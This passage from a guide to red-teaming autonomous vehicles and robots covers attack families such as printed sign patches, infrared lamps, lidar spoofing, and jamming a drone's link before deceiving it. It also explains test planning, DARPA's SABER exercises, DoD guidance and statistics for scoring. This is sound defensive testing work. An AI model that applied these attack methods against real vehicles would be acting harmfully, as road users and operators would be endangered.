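L(s,a) is the loss when the attacker takes action a in situation s, averaged over repeated runs if the result varies. A_B(s) is again the set of actions available within budget B. "Max" selects the action with the largest loss. The formula still averages over situations, so the attacker can adapt to dusk or rain but cannot choose when they occur.

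In an invented example, a car approaches the same stop sign by day 80% of the time and at night 20% of the time. The loss is 1 if it fails to stop and 0 if it stops, so the average loss is the share of approaches on which the car fails to stop. The table shows failure rates in per cent.

| Attacker's action | Day | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Printed pattern | 20 | 5 | 17 |
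| Infrared lamp | 0.1 | 60 | 12 |
| More harmful of the two at each time | 20 | 60 | 28 |

The first formula gives 0.12% and the second gives 28%. An attacker who had to commit to one method in advance would use the printed pattern and cause failures on 17% of approaches. One who could also choose the time would use the lamp at night and cause failures on 60% of night approaches. The tester should use the calculation that matches what the attacker in the threat model can choose, and when. For example, an attacker who puts up a sticker for weeks has to choose in advance, while one waiting at the roadside with a lamp can pick the moment.

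The second formula also shows the benefit of a partial repair. If engineers made the car ignore the printed pattern completely, the attacker could still use the lamp at night, so the worst failure rate within the attacker's budget would fall from 28% to about 12%.

The 28% failure rate applies only to approaches with an attacker, which are a minority, so it does not predict how often the car will fail overall. If an attacker is present on a share q of approaches, independently of the time of day, the overall failure rate in per cent is 0.12(1 − q) + 28q. Attacks cause more than half of all failures once q exceeds about 0.4%, or one approach in 234. Since q may be unknown, a tester should report the two averages separately and let the operator try several values of q.

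The maximum is also hard to measure because testers can try only some of the possible actions, so the worst loss they find is usually lower than the true one. And attackers do not always want to cause the most harm. The parcel thieves would choose the action that best holds the robot still, even if another would injure someone. In such cases, the tester should choose the action that best serves the attacker's goal and score the result by the harm it causes.

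### Counting the tests at a junction

Suppose the junction car's domain has four attributes, and the tester adds two for the attacker:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Crossroads with stop signs, crossroads with lights, roundabout, unmarked junction | 4 |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Traffic | None, light, heavy | 3 |
| Attack family | Altered or missing signs, printed patterns, projected light, sensor spoofing, text, obstruction | 6 |
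| Attacker level | Household materials, shop-bought electronics, custom equipment | 3 |

The first four attributes give 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations, or *cells*. The six attack families and three attacker levels give each cell 18 attacked versions, for a total of 2,592. Each cell also needs an unattacked run for comparison, which adds 144 runs.

A cell needs more than one attempt, because an attacker can move a sign or change the timing of a signal. If each of the 2,592 attacked cells gets 20 five-minute attempts, the programme takes 4,320 hours.

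If the tester has evidence that projected light never works by day, they can omit those 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 cells, one for each combination of road, weather, traffic and attacker level. If each attacker level includes everything the lower levels can do, an attack that succeeds with household materials also doesn't need to be repeated with custom equipment under the same conditions. The tester should record the reason for each omission, because a brighter projector could make the daytime cells relevant again.

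*Pairwise coverage* reduces the number of cells to test much further. The tester chooses cells so that every value of one attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. The six attributes have 217 such pairs of values, and each test covers 15 of them. The two largest attributes, with six attack families and four road types, make 24 pairs. Each test covers only one of these, so the tester needs at least 24 tests. With 20 five-minute attempts each, 24 tests take 40 hours.

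Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions. Suppose lidar spoofing works only in fog at a roundabout. Pairwise coverage guarantees a test of spoofing in fog, a test of spoofing at a roundabout, and a test of some attack in fog at a roundabout, but not a test that combines all three conditions. There are 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 combinations of attack family, road type and weather, so 24 tests leave at least 72 untested. An attacker who can try several foggy roundabouts may find a failure that the tests missed.

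Covering every combination of values for any three of the six attributes takes at least 96 tests. If that is too many, the tester can cover three-way combinations only for three attributes that are likely to interact. Light and weather affect many sensor attacks, so one choice is attack family, light and weather, which have 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations. The tester can run all 72 and vary the road, traffic and attacker level among them so that every pair of values from different attributes still occurs.

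Each of the 2,592 cells includes only one attack family. Six families form 15 pairs, so testing every pair in each of the 144 cells, at three shared attacker levels, would add 6,480 cells. The tester can instead start with pairs that could plausibly reinforce each other, such as a false lidar object and a matching image projected for the camera.

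## Running the tests in simulation, on a track and in the field

No single method can cover every test in a plan. A simulator can repeat one junction thousands of times but has to imitate light, ink and laser pulses. On a track these are real, but testers may manage only a few dozen runs a day. Testers therefore search for failures mainly in simulation, then check them on a track or in the field.

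| Stage | Attacks it reproduces well | What it distorts or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed data | Forged records, injected video, text in an image | Anything that depends on how the system's response changes the scene |
| Closed-loop simulation | Missing signs, roadside objects, hostile driving | Printed colours, glare, laser returns, human reactions |
| Hardware with real sensors | Prints, masks, infrared, laser pulses, false satellite signals | Distance, movement, aiming, sunlight |
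| Closed track | Signs, patches, obstacles and spoofing at real distances | Ordinary traffic, high speeds, most kinds of weather |
| Field exercise | Combined attacks on the whole system, including its operators | Rare conditions, because there are few runs |

### Replay and simulation

In a replay test, the tester feeds recorded or edited data into the software. If the attacker would submit a file anyway, as with a forged claim photograph, replay is almost identical to the real attack. It is less faithful for a car, because the recording doesn't respond to the software's decisions. If a false lane line makes the software steer left, the next recorded frame still shows the view from the original path.

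A closed-loop simulation calculates each new view from the car's last action. It suits tests of attacks on the planner because these attacks depend more on where objects are than on how they look. For example, the roadside boxes that Wan and colleagues found to cause stop decisions in simulation also caused them when Autoware processed lidar data from a real car.

Spoofing is harder to simulate. A basic lidar simulator traces a line from the sensor to the nearest surface and records one clean point. The tester then adds false points directly to the result, without having to hit a moving sensor or predict when it will fire, which are the attacker's hardest tasks. On a real lidar, small timing errors could blur a fake car beyond recognition. The simulation can also understate an attack, because a strong pulse may overload the receiver and erase real points nearby.

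Colours in the simulator may also differ from those the camera records in the field, because a printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen and a camera records the same ink differently at noon and at dusk. A tester can print a colour chart, photograph it with the vehicle's camera in several kinds of light, and use the recorded values in the simulator.

Simulated people are often the least realistic part of a simulation. A programmed driver may wait forever behind a stopped robotaxi, whereas a real one might overtake. If an attack depends on how people react, the tester can let people drive the simulated cars or have a real remote operator watch the simulated video.

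Simulated random errors also need realistic timing. Suppose an attack hides a sign in half of all frames, and the tracker drops the sign after six misses in a row. If the simulator decides each frame independently, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. On a real approach, the misses may come together, for instance while the sun reflects off the sign. Fifteen consecutive misses in 30 frames is also a rate of 50%, but the tracker would drop the sign every time.

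### How well simulated results carry over

The gap between digital and physical results depends on the type of attack. The RAND researchers' patches defeated detectors almost completely when added digitally, but the printed ones worked only at low altitude. Text seems to lose much less of its effect. CHAI's signs misled GPT-4o about as often in the physical robot trial as in digital images, although the tasks differed. Large letters probably survive printing and distance better than a patch's fine detail.

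Track tests show when a simulator has overstated an attack, but the tester may never try an attack on the track if the simulator understated it. To estimate how often the simulator misses an attack that works, the tester should also run a random sample of the conditions in which the simulated attack failed. Suppose it failed in 400 conditions and the tester repeats 60 of them on the track. If the attack succeeds in three, the simulator has probably missed about 5%, or 20 of the 400. Even if it succeeds in none, the true rate could be almost 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

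In Manual 5000.101, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) tells testers to use simulation for rare and dangerous conditions, but also requires them to validate how accurately it represents the system and its surroundings.

### Real sensors, a track and the field

The next step is to attack the real sensor on a bench. A tester can hold a mask in front of the production camera, fire a laser at the lidar, or send false satellite signals to the receiver through a cable. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the sensor's output goes to the driving software, whose commands move a simulated car. A bench test can settle basic questions, such as whether the camera's filter blocks infrared. But it makes some attacks look easier than they are, because the attacker does not have to aim at a passing car. Showing the camera images on a screen adds other errors, because a screen is much dimmer than sunlight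 and has a pixel grid.

A closed track restores distance and movement, but safety limits the speed. Zimmer and colleagues drove no faster than 30 km/h in their infrared tests. At that speed, a car takes 1.8 seconds to go from 35 to 20 metres before a sign, and its camera records 54 frames at 30 frames per second. At 50 km/h, it would record only 32. The slower test gives the system more chances to recognise the sign, with less motion blur. Testers also replace pedestrians and cars with foam targets, and should check that every sensor detects these as it would real people and vehicles.

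A field exercise uses the complete system with the people who operate and maintain it. It can show whether a remote operator notices a staged obstruction while watching several other robots, or whether data from an attack ends up in the next training set. Staff who know a test is under way may pay more attention than usual. The company can reduce this effect by telling them the month of the exercise but not the day.

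### Generating scenarios

Testers tend to test the attacks they have read about, so they also use software such as PlanFuzz to generate scenarios. DoD recommends several general techniques, including *fuzz testing*, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and *differential testing*, which compares the outputs of similar systems to find disagreements that may indicate a fault.

Differential testing helps when nobody has worked out the correct answer in advance. A tester can run the old and new releases of a planner on the same strange scene and examine every disagreement. It misses any fault that the compared systems share, such as the ring weakness found in several Go programs.

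*RedPhys* (2026) is a platform that uses an AI agent to test models that interpret or act in physical scenes. The agent analyses each scene, derives objectives for an attacker and uses them to generate test cases. It looks for failures such as predicting the wrong action or misjudging whether a task succeeded. *RedPhys* argues that other red-teaming benchmarks concentrate on harmful text and do not systematically cover altered images or misleading writing in a scene.

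Testers have to check generated scenes against the threat model before counting them. An agent may propose a picture that fools the system but that no attacker could create on a real street with €200 and a day's preparation.

### What the red team knows and how long it has

A red team with full access to the model finds weaknesses fastest, and its results still apply if the design leaks. A team that can only observe the system from the pavement gives a better idea of what an outsider can do. If the same people do both tests, they should start with limited access, because they cannot forget what they learn about the model. If they succeed only after seeing the model, the system was relying partly on secrecy for protection.

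The team should be free to change its attack after each failure, as the attackers in the pop-up tests were. If the developers also update the system during the test, the tester must record which version faced which attack.

Suppose a team has 20 working days and gets its only success on day 18. In a ten-day test, the team would have had no successes. The test report should therefore give the date of each success and state whether the team was still making progress when the test ended.

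Who is on a red team affects what it finds. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and surroundings interact, and it recommends teams with varied expertise. For a delivery robot, this could mean adding a sensor engineer and a former courier to a group of machine-learning specialists.

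### Attack families that developers have not seen

DoD requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. To test how a system responds to unexpected attacks, the tester also has to withhold whole families of attacks. If developers train on 500 stickers and the tester holds back another 100, the result shows only how well the system handles stickers.

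*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report for the US Air Force, found that researchers design defences against known attacks and that these defences are not effective against new ones. The Go experiments of 2024 broadly support this. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against but usually lost to a new attacker when it searched little. It usually won when it searched more, so a defence against known attacks can give some protection against new ones.

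A single score for withheld attacks is hard to interpret, because those attacks may be weaker than the known ones. The tester should run both sets of attacks before and after the developers add their defences. The table uses invented figures to show the percentage of attacks that the system resists.

| | Known families | Withheld families |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defences | 40 | 55 |
| After the defences | 95 | 60 |
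| Improvement | 55 | 5 |

The system resists most of the withheld attacks, but the new defences contributed little to that result.

Withheld attack families should work through a different mechanism from the known ones. If developers have added a map check to catch counterfeit signs, the same check will probably catch projected signs too. Developers learn about a withheld family once they see the results, so the next release needs a different one. A tester who has six families and withholds two per release will run out after three releases unless the red team invents more.

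### DARPA's SABER exercises

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, puts many of these choices into practice in its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield as largely unknown, because nobody has demonstrated attacks on such systems in operational settings.

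According to DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), researchers have often assumed direct control of a model's inputs and full access to its weights without explaining how an attacker would get either. They have also tended to test single inputs, whereas a patch in a field has to work despite changes in light, weather, distance and angle. DARPA therefore treats published results as an upper bound that real attacks may not reach.

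But the bound applies only to each attack as published, and an attacker who combines several methods might do better. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says researchers have not fully explored such combinations.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight points of attack. An attacker can alter the surroundings to corrupt future training data, disturb the sensors, corrupt the feed from the sensors, gain access to the database, change the model, degrade the data the model receives in use, query it for information, or show it a trigger or patch. SABER combines four kinds of method, abbreviated PACE: physical changes, adversarial AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare, which uses radio waves, light or other radiation to disturb sensors and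 links.

For example, a red team might break into a computer, copy the model's weights and use them to design an adversarial patch to place along the vehicle's route. Taking over the steering directly is outside the programme because it bypasses the AI. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the rest of the pipeline.

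DARPA plans two exercises:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar, radar | Optical camera, perhaps a thermal one |
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed | Make missions fail |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Planned location | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |

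The ground vehicle follows predictable paths, so the red team can prepare a place in advance, but the team has to deal with more sensors. The drone has fewer sensors but can approach from any direction. Its developers want it to finish a mission even if jamming cuts off its human operator. The red team could therefore jam the link first, so that the drone has to rely on its own perception, and then deceive it.

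DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that tests will include white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Hidden-box access appears to mean that the red team cannot query the model or see any of its design. The call for proposals rules out giving the team passwords, model weights or planted backdoors in advance. These statements are compatible if the team receives varying amounts of information but has to break into the system on its own. DARPA also plans to vary how stealthy the attacks are.

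The red team learns from each experiment but has no ongoing exchange with the teams that provide the vehicles. Although DARPA will share findings with those teams, improving their systems is outside the programme. SABER should therefore show how much attackers improve with practice, but may show less about how well they do against a defender who also adapts.

Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting about a week, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for judging the new ones. By the ninth month, the team will also have had months to get to know the vehicle, which weakens the comparison. A second team with the same practice but only the old tools would help separate the effect of the new tools from that of practice. The government team both carries out the attacks and evaluates the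 exercises, so an independent evaluator would make the results more convincing.

DARPA originally expected to start its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program in November 2025. SAM Daily (2026) lists a $3.9 million SABER contract with BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026, and BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million one with Lockheed Martin dated the same day. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests.

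If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise was due to start in June 2026 and the drone exercise is due in March 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early October 2026. Exercise participants need a security clearance and DARPA reviews publications in advance, so detailed results may never become public. For now, testers can learn from SABER's design but have no evidence from it about how often such attacks work.

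### US defence guidance

DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, makes some adversarial testing compulsory. Live-fire tests, which examine whether a system survives attack and can destroy its targets, must include data poisoning, evasion, and attempts to query the AI or extract information from it. Tests of the AI model itself "may" include its performance under attack, but don't have to. The manual defines evasion as any deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, so the term includes covering a sign as well as adding a small perturbation. DoD lets each test plan set the attack families, the red team's access and the time allowed.

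In their 2023 findings, the National Academies emphasized ordinary computer security more. They wrote that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to a model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. They also judged that benchmark data are inadequate for simulating operational attacks and that the effects on people who work with AI are poorly understood.

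The finding about access is too broad. The same chapter acknowledges that an attacker can manipulate the surroundings without touching the model, or prepare an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it to the target. Its research recommendation to red-team two scenarios is more useful to a tester. In one, the adversary stays outside the network and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial. In the other, the adversary tries to break into the network before attacking the AI.

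The National Academies and DARPA agree that laboratory results are a poor predictor of results in operation. The Academies infer that many published attacks are impractical, while DARPA treats their practicality as an open question. DARPA's position is the safer basis for a test plan until someone publishes field results.

Both SABER and the DoD manual exclude generative AI, and the manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They therefore give little help with testing against signs that mislead a vision-language model or opponents that exploit a learned policy.

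Newer guidance covers earlier stages of development. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), has also issued *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual on cyber tests during development.

### Permission, isolation and disclosure

A red team needs written permission from the owners of the system and the test site. Tests with radio, lasers or drones usually need a regulator's approval too. In most countries, broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals outdoors without authorisation is illegal, because the signals can mislead aircraft and emergency services far beyond the test site. Testers can contain the signals by sending them through a cable or working in a shielded room.

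Drivers on public roads must not be able to see a counterfeit sign on the track. The team can number every sign, poster and patch and check at the end of the day that none is missing. They should test software agents on copied web pages, like those in the pop-up study, with invented accounts and no internet access. A bank can test forged identities on a separate copy of its system, using the faces of volunteers who have agreed to this.

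The emergency stop must not depend on the component under attack. If the team jams a drone's radio link, the stop command cannot travel over that link. A safety driver needs brakes that override the software, and should test them before each session. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends broadening military test safety policies to suit autonomous systems, so that tests can run more efficiently. For example, a parcel robot at walking pace may need fewer precautions than a lorry.

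If the team finds a weakness in a product already on sale, it should tell the maker privately, provide enough detail to reproduce the fault, and agree on a publication date. If the fault is in a supplier's part, the supplier's other customers also need a warning. Hardware takes longer to fix than software, so the operator may need a temporary measure, such as keeping cars without infrared filters off certain routes at night. The public report can give the test conditions and success rates without a printable pattern or transmitter settings.

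## Scoring the whole system and acting on the result

A week of tests can produce thousands of frames in which the system missed a sign or detected a car that was not there. An operator cannot tell from these counts alone whether a vehicle would have crashed. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, for example, the system missed the patterned stop signs in about 45% of frames, but the car always stopped.

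A test of the whole system has to include the rest of the driving software, the vehicle's speed and brakes, and the situation on the road. *SoK*, the survey of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues, provides a quicker check based on how precisely the attacker controls an error, how long the error lasts and how close it is to the vehicle. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames counts as intermittent, but it can still mislead a tracker, which may then make the error persistent enough to mislead the module that predicts other vehicles' motion. Only an error close to the vehicle leads to braking or a collision. These rules are expert judgements, so they can help a tester decide what to run first but cannot replace a test of the whole system.

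### Four cars and thirty combinations

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested published hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs and one could read both, which made five functions to attack. The study reproduced three attacks and prepared each on two surrogate models, giving 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, and tested each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

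Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the car that read both types of sign, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

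The 6.67% average is of little use to the owner of the vulnerable car, because an attacker can rent the same model, find out which pattern works, and use only that one.

The tests took place in afternoon sun on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres before a sign, while at 35 mph it takes about three. The cars therefore had much longer to detect each sign than they would at normal speeds, so the study may understate how often these attacks would succeed on the road.

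### Cars that remember signs

The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, while an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds. The cars dropped the sign only after passing its position.

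Memory cannot be the whole explanation. The car without this memory also resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that any attack fooled had this memory. The cars' detectors probably differ too, but the researchers could not inspect them because they are closed products.

Still, memory greatly changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a car has m moments at which it could detect and memorise a sign. A hiding attack must succeed at all of them, while an appearing attack needs only one. If the moments are independent, the chances of overall success are

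$$P_{hide} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{appear} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

Here h_j is the chance that an attack hides a real sign at moment j, and a_j is the chance that an attack makes a false one appear. A hiding attack with a 90% chance at each of ten moments succeeds overall 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. An appearing attack with only a 10% chance at each moment succeeds overall 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time.

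Real moments are rarely independent, because the same glare or shadow can last for most of an approach. Suppose the light helps a hiding attack on four approaches out of five, giving it a 99% chance of success at each moment, and on the fifth the chance is 54%. The average chance at each moment is still 90%, but the attack now succeeds overall about 72% of the time. The table gives the overall success rates in per cent, with a mirror-image example for the appearing attack.

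| Relation between the ten moments | Hiding, 90% at each | Appearing, 10% at each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35 | 65 |
| Partly correlated, as in the example | 72 | 28 |
| All succeed or all fail together | 90 | 10 |

Correlation between frames therefore helps attacks that hide objects and hinders attacks that make objects appear. A tester can avoid estimating this correlation by scoring complete approaches instead of multiplying per-frame rates.

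### Estimating the effect of memory

Few researchers can test a fleet of cars, so the same study proposes a measure that they can calculate from a model's frame rates. For hiding attacks it is

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The distance d over which the model normally detects the sign is divided into n equal stretches, and f_i is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack hides the sign. The car's speed is v, and t is the minimum time it needs to memorise a sign. The car therefore has d/(vt) moments in total and d/(nvt) in each stretch. The measure for appearing attacks, SysAA, multiplies the attack's failure rates in the same way and subtracts the result from 1.

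With full knowledge of the model, one attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average but had a SysHA of 6.6%. It did worst between 5 and 10 metres, where it hid the sign in 10% of frames. When the researchers transferred all three attacks to six other models, the attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average but had an average SysHA of 12.6%, which is closer to the 6.67% they measured on the cars.

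The measures can also reverse a ranking. One research group published both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the hiding attack had about three times the frame rate of the appearing attack. But it scored only 45.1% on SysHA, while the appearing attack scored 87.6% on SysAA.

Both measures assume that moments are independent, and they treat the average per-frame success rate as the chance of success over a whole moment. Suppose a moment contains 20 independent frames and the car memorises the sign after one detection. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames succeeds for the whole moment only 12% of the time. If the car needs several detections in a row, the attack succeeds much more often. The researchers did not know the cars' exact rule, so they averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

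A tester with access to a car can estimate t by showing it a sign for shorter and shorter times. For attacks that turn one sign into another, the tester should also show two speed limits in succession and note which one the car keeps.

### What happens after the model is fooled

A wrong display may do no harm if the driver or an automatic brake responds in time. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a closed-loop simulation of OpenPilot. The simulated car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations, such as a lead car braking suddenly or another car cutting in.

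The researchers simulated three attacks. One made the car ahead seem farther away, one disturbed the steering as a patch on the road might, and one combined the two. They also simulated a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, a limiter that blocks extreme commands, and automatic emergency braking.

Emergency braking depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 15 metres ahead. The time to collision is 1.5 seconds, so the system should brake fully, because its threshold for full braking at this speed is about 2.0 seconds. At this range, the attack adds 38 metres to the estimated gap. If the system uses the false estimate, it calculates 5.3 seconds and does not brake, because braking starts at 5.26 seconds.

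With no attack and no safety functions, the car crashed in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them when the lead car braked to a stop. Under attack, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the percentage of these accidents that each combination of safety functions prevented.

| Safety functions | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 40 | 48 | 69 |
| Emergency braking with the false data | 19 | 40 | 26 |
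| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100 | 41 | 42 |
| Driver and limiter | 45 | 46 | 38 |
| Driver, limiter and braking with the false data | 51 | 47 | 50 |
| Driver, limiter and braking with an independent sensor | 100 | 53 | 52 |

Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by false distances, but only when it had its own sensor. Steering attacks were harder to counter because the car left its lane quickly. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of those accidents, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds.

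For the combined attack, the driver alone did better than all three safety functions together. Chen and colleagues blame the emergency braking, which overrode the driver, but the limiter is a more likely cause. The driver and limiter without emergency braking prevented even fewer accidents (38%), so adding the brake appears to have helped. Testers should add safety functions one at a time, because if they change two at once they can blame the wrong one.

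The researchers added the errors to the model's output instead of using real patches, so every simulated attack fooled the model. The results therefore apply only when an attack succeeds. If a real patch caused the same distance error on 20% of approaches and the driver prevented 40% of the resulting accidents, 12% of approaches would end in a crash. The driver also followed fixed rules, and a robotaxi has no driver to intervene.

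Counting crashes also leaves out how serious they are. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If an attack delays braking until the car is 9 metres from an obstacle, the car hits it at about 25 km/h, and if the delay leaves only 6 metres, at about 35 km/h. A tester should record the impact speed for crashes, the shortest time to collision for near misses, and the hardest braking for false alarms.

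### What a run of failed attacks proves

If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance that it fails in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 30 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 9.5%. After three failures, as in the tests of commercial cars, it is 63%. Three successes out of three are equally imprecise, since any rate above 37% is plausible. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* states that statistical significance cannot be calculated for three identical results because they do not vary. But the limit can be calculated without variation, and tests of single combinations should report it.

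The researchers could not easily have done more runs. They estimated that 30 per sign would have taken at least ten hours for each car, during which the light would have changed. Spreading the runs over several days would keep the light similar, but runs on the same day may then share a result. A rough correction is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where k is the number of runs per day and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same day. Thirty runs at ten a day with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 5.5 independent ones, and the limit rises from 9.5% to about 42%.

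These limits apply to one fixed attack repeated under the tested conditions. An attacker who fails 30 times will try something else, and the limits don't cover that new attack. Suppose a red team tries 30 patterns, and one always works while the rest never do. The average success rate is about 3%, but an attacker who finds the right pattern succeeds every time. The test report should therefore give the success rate of the best attack and how much work it took to find it.

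The tester needs fresh runs to measure the best attack's success rate. Suppose 100 patterns each have a true success rate of 10%, and the team tries each one ten times. There is about a 72% chance that at least one pattern will succeed four or more times by luck.

### Setting limits before the test

An operator should decide in advance what result is acceptable for each attack family, just as biometric testers report a separate error rate for each type of fake. One way to set the limit is to start from the harm the operator can tolerate:

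$$p_{limit} = \frac{H}{N\,c}$$

H is the tolerable number of harmful events per year, N is the expected number of attacks per year, and c is the chance that a successful attack causes harm. Suppose an operator expects its cars to meet a covered stop sign 200 times a year, expects half of the resulting failures to be dangerous, and will tolerate one dangerous failure every two years. The limit is then H/(N × c) = 0.5/(200 × 0.5) = 0.5%.

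The operator would need about 600 independent runs without a failure to show that the car meets the limit. If the track can provide only 60, the operator has not shown this. It could use a validated simulation for more runs, add a map check, or keep the cars away from junctions where a missing sign would be most dangerous. The number of attacks, N, is often a guess, so the operator should also calculate the limit for a much higher N.

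The table gives invented limits for one car. For attacks, each limit applies to the highest plausible rate given the results, rather than the observed rate.

| Attack family | Failure | Limit | Temporary measure if the car fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or missing stop signs | Car enters the junction without stopping | 0.5% | Use only junctions whose signs are mapped |
| Printed patterns on signs | Same | 2% for the best pattern found | Inspect signs along the route |
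| Lidar spoofing | Hard braking for a false object | 5% | Drive more slowly when sensors disagree |
| Objects beside the lane | Standstill of over two minutes | 5% | Alert a remote operator sooner |
| No attack | Any of these failures | No worse than the last release | Keep the last release in service |

### Fixes that move the weakness

A repair can improve one result while making another worse. In the earlier example with ten moments, suppose the engineers make the car wait for two detections before it memorises a sign. The appearing attack's overall success rate falls from 65% to 26%, but the hiding attack's rises from 35% to 74%.

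The simulations of OpenPilot include a similar case. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to take over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. Under the false-distance attack, the network reduced the share of runs with a forward collision from 82.5% to 1.7%. But the share in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.8%, even though the network received accurate sensor data.

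Retraining a model on attacked images can have side effects. In separate tests of defences, Chen and colleagues trained OpenPilot's distance model on a mixture of attacks. For cars within 20 metres, this cut the average error under the strongest attack from 34 metres to about 6. But when the car ahead was 60 to 80 metres away and only random noise was added, the retrained model placed it 43 metres too close on average, which could cause needless braking. Errors at that range stayed below 2 metres under the other attacks, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

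They also trained a stop-sign detector on one type of printed pattern and tested it on images altered by a simpler attack. Its mean average precision was 41, compared with 73 for the original detector under the same attack. Repairing each image with a generative model worked better against several attacks, but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres.

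After any repair, the tester should therefore rerun every attack family that could reach the changed part, along with the ordinary driving tests. The red team also needs time to attack the repair itself.

### Incident reports and updates

Tests cannot cover every attack, so an operator also has to learn from those that happen in service. A useful incident record includes the raw sensor data from before and after the event, the software version, the contents of the tracker and sign memory, and the remote operator's actions. Someone should photograph the scene before anyone removes the sign or boxes.

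Hiding attacks leave no detection in the log, so an operator can look for them by searching for road signs that are on the map but that the car did not detect, or that one car missed and others detected. Parked vans, overgrown trees or map errors will explain most of these cases. The operator should still count them, because they show how often the same failure happens without an attacker.

Owners may not learn about a weakness even after careful disclosure. The researchers who tested the four commercial cars informed the manufacturers and agreed not to identify the vulnerable model. They instead published a list of five models that included the four they had tested. Withholding the name makes the attack harder to target, but owners cannot tell whether their car is affected.

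Vehicles running the same software usually have the same weakness, so the speed of the response matters. If a known trick causes two incidents a week and a properly tested update takes six weeks, waiting for the update would allow about 12 more incidents. Restricting routes or giving remote operators a new instruction may take only a day, and gives the engineers time to test the update. The fleet operator should also be able to restore the previous software version quickly.

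Some changes should trigger new tests even if nobody has reported an incident:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model weights or training data | All attack families, with newly designed patterns |
| New camera, lens, filter or windscreen | Printed patterns, projections, infrared and blinding |
| Different rule for tracking, memory or fusion | Both hiding and appearing attacks |
| Different safety buffer or rule for giving way | Roadside objects and hostile driving |
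| New city, speed limit or operating hours | Attacks that depend on signs, light or braking distance |
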